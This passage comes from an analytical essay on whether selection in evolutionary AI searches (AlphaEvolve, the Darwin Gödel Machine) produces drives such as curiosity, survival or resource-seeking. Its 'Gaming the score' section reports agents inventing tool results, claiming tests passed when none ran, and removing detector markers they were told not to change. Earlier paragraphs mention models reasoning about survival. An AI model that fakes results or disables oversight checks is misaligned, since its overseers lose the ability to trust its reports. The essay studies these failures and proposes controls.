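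In 500 attempts, people discovered 42 elements on average, GPT-4o discovered 35, and o1, an early reasoning model, discovered 177. An element's potential had almost no influence on most models' choices, but it influenced o1's choices more than people's. The players were told to discover new elements, so favouring elements with potential helped them succeed. The result fits the argument that more capable learners can seek options as a strategy, without any built-in liking for them.

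### Copied, prompted or selected

Masumori and Ikegami trace the models' survival behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. If so, natural selection is the outer loop behind the behaviour, but it acted on people, who wrote about what they wanted. The models then learned to continue that writing. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence about whether selection among artificial agents would produce the same drives.

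A scenario can also prompt the behaviour that is then attributed to a drive. In one of the simulations Huang and colleagues use to check their scores, an agent has to analyse and delete a piece of malicious software. They classify the expected misbehaviour, secretly keeping a copy, as curiosity. But in the example they print, the agent's instructions already include archiving the dangerous part in a hidden folder before deleting the original, so an agent could keep a copy without curiosity, simply by following them. Masumori and Ikegami's instructions are less leading, but they do list killing a neighbour for its energy as an available action, in a world where there is little else to do.

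If a model learned from human stories to protect itself, and kept doing so when this served no other goal, that copied motive would still meet the definition of a drive. The behaviour could be dangerous whatever its origin. But the studies cannot show that an outer loop selected the drive because agents with it scored better. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened some of these tendencies, weakened them or left them unchanged, and tests on finished models cannot separate its effects from those of the training text.

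### Evolving programs and agents

Evolutionary searches around language models do have an outer loop with an explicit score. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs. A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the results. The system picks a parent program from its database, along with a few others as examples, and prompts a Gemini model to propose changes. It then runs the new program and stores it with its score. The best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years. Tamulevičius has since announced that AlphaEvolve is generally available on Google Cloud.

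Most programs that AlphaEvolve evolves, such as procedures for multiplying matrices, do not learn or explore. Even when the evolved program trains a neural network, as in the white paper's example of image classification, the network learns from labelled pictures it does not choose, so curiosity could not help it. Several of the scores also favour programs that use fewer resources. AlphaEvolve found better ways to schedule work in Google's data centres and sped up the training of the model it runs on because its users asked for efficiency.

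The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a better candidate because it evolves agents that act. It started with one coding agent, a language model with code that let it run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose a parent agent from its archive. The parent studied records of its attempts at test problems, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its own code. The system then tested the copy on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and archived it if it could still edit code. The best agent solved 50% of the problems, up from 20% at the start.

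The two systems compare as follows:

| | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| What the outer loop selects | Program code and, optionally, the prompts for changing it | An agent's code, including its tools and working methods |
| What stays fixed | The language models' weights | The language model's weights and the rules of the search |
| Lifetime | One evaluation, which can take about 100 hours of computing | Up to 200 separate software problems |
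| Score | Whatever the user's function measures | Share of problems solved |

The evolved coding agents gained finer control over viewing and editing files. They also began to attempt a problem several times and have a language model choose the best attempt. These improvements were general, because they also helped when Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search, the original agent solved 19% of the problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

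Making several attempts uses more computing power, which the score did not penalise. This is the closest these results come to selection for resource use, but nothing suggests that the agents want computing power for its own sake. The extra attempts are part of a procedure written in code. An agent might run that procedure even on problems where one attempt is enough, and so appear to pass the persistence test just by following a fixed routine.

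The test problems also gave curiosity little chance to improve an agent's score. The agents can learn only in context, and each problem is a separate repair job. Exploring a code base helps if it leads to the repair. Information that would be useful only later does not raise the score, so the theory of bounded learners gives little reason to expect a lasting drive to collect it.

### Novelty in the search and curiosity in the agent

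Many of these systems reward novelty, but the reward is part of the search algorithm, not the programs it evolves. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves programs for finding documents, sorts them into a grid by code length and by how much they differ from the other programs. A new program enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the program already there. A long, unusual program that scores 60 can therefore stay in the archive alongside a short, ordinary one that scores 80. The system also keeps several separate populations, called "islands", and occasionally moves the best programs between them. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), AlphaEvolve's database draws on the same two ideas.

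The archive stops the search from settling too early on one design. In tests with *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same type, the grid method was necessary to surpass AlphaEvolve's results. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a different rule, choosing parents more often if they score well and less often if they already have many offspring. The lower weight for parents with many offspring resembles a count bonus, except that it counts visits to designs instead of places. The rule helped, since the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their own parents.

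An evolutionary search that strongly favors novel programs can still produce one that never looks at anything new. Exploration can also evolve when the search keeps only the top scorer, if exploring raises the score. Researchers therefore have to observe what an evolved agent does within its lifetime to find out whether it is curious, because a varied archive is not evidence of curiosity.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a newer system that guides its search with a score for a whole clade, meaning an agent together with its descendants. This score could favour an agent that tries something useless to itself but valuable to its descendants, whereas a score for the agent alone would not. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. If agents could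 rewrite the rules of the search too, selection might act on a preference for novelty, which would then no longer come only from the designers.

### Gaming the score

Zhang and colleagues report a case of an agent gaming its score. The language model sometimes made up a tool's results without running the tool, for example by reporting that tests had passed when none had been run. To select against this, they had the system print special markers whenever an agent really used a tool, and checked whether the model was imitating them. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by making real improvements, such as deleting invented results. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications by removing the markers, which it had been told not to change. The false results continued, but the detector could no longer find them.

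Selection can favour disabling a detector, which looks like evading oversight, even in agents with no drive for control. A comment in the modified code describes the change as a move to a more structured format. The language model may have intended nothing else, but the change raised the score regardless. The agents could not see the code that checked for imitation, and Zhang and colleagues found that gaming was more common when agents could see it.

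Developers of later systems have added defences. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a search in which a second agent reviews each new program and rejects any that exploit the scoring function. This should remove obvious cheats, but it also favours those the reviewer misses.

Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in their evolved agents, but this is weak evidence about whether evolution selected general drives. The agents worked in isolated environments with strict time limits and limited network access, so they had little chance to acquire anything, and nobody measured whether they tried.

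### The missing measurements

The evidence lacks a comparison with evolution that ignores the score. The language model that writes an agent's new features was trained on text about exploration, caching and spare computing capacity, so it may add them whether or not they help. Researchers could run the same search twice, choosing parents by score in one and at random in the other. If information-gathering or resource-gathering spread only when parents were chosen by score, selection would be the likely cause. Zhang and colleagues ran controls without the archive or without the agents' ability to improve the code that modifies them, but none with random selection. Each search would need several runs, and one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench takes about two weeks.

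The agents would also need lifetimes in which a drive could improve their scores. For example, each agent could work through 50 related problems in one code base, keep its notes from one problem to the next, and be scored on the total solved. Exploring early would then help with later problems, and the experimenters could apply the persistence test to that exploration. To test for a drive to acquire resources, they could offer computing power that the agent does not need, then change how the agent can obtain it. An agent that only follows a fixed procedure would fail to find the new method, while one that seeks computing power as a goal might look for it.

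Separating the effects of human text from those of later training requires a different control. Developers could train two copies of one language model by reinforcement learning, starting from the same weights. One copy would train on tasks where extra resources always help, and the other on tasks where they are often worthless. Both copies would already have been trained on the same human stories about survival and ambition. If only the copy for which resources always helped went on to collect them in new situations where they were useless, the difference would have to come from the later training. Huang and colleagues' tests of intrinsic and instrumental power would suit this comparison, with separate scores before, during and after training. None of the studies described here followed a model through training in this way.
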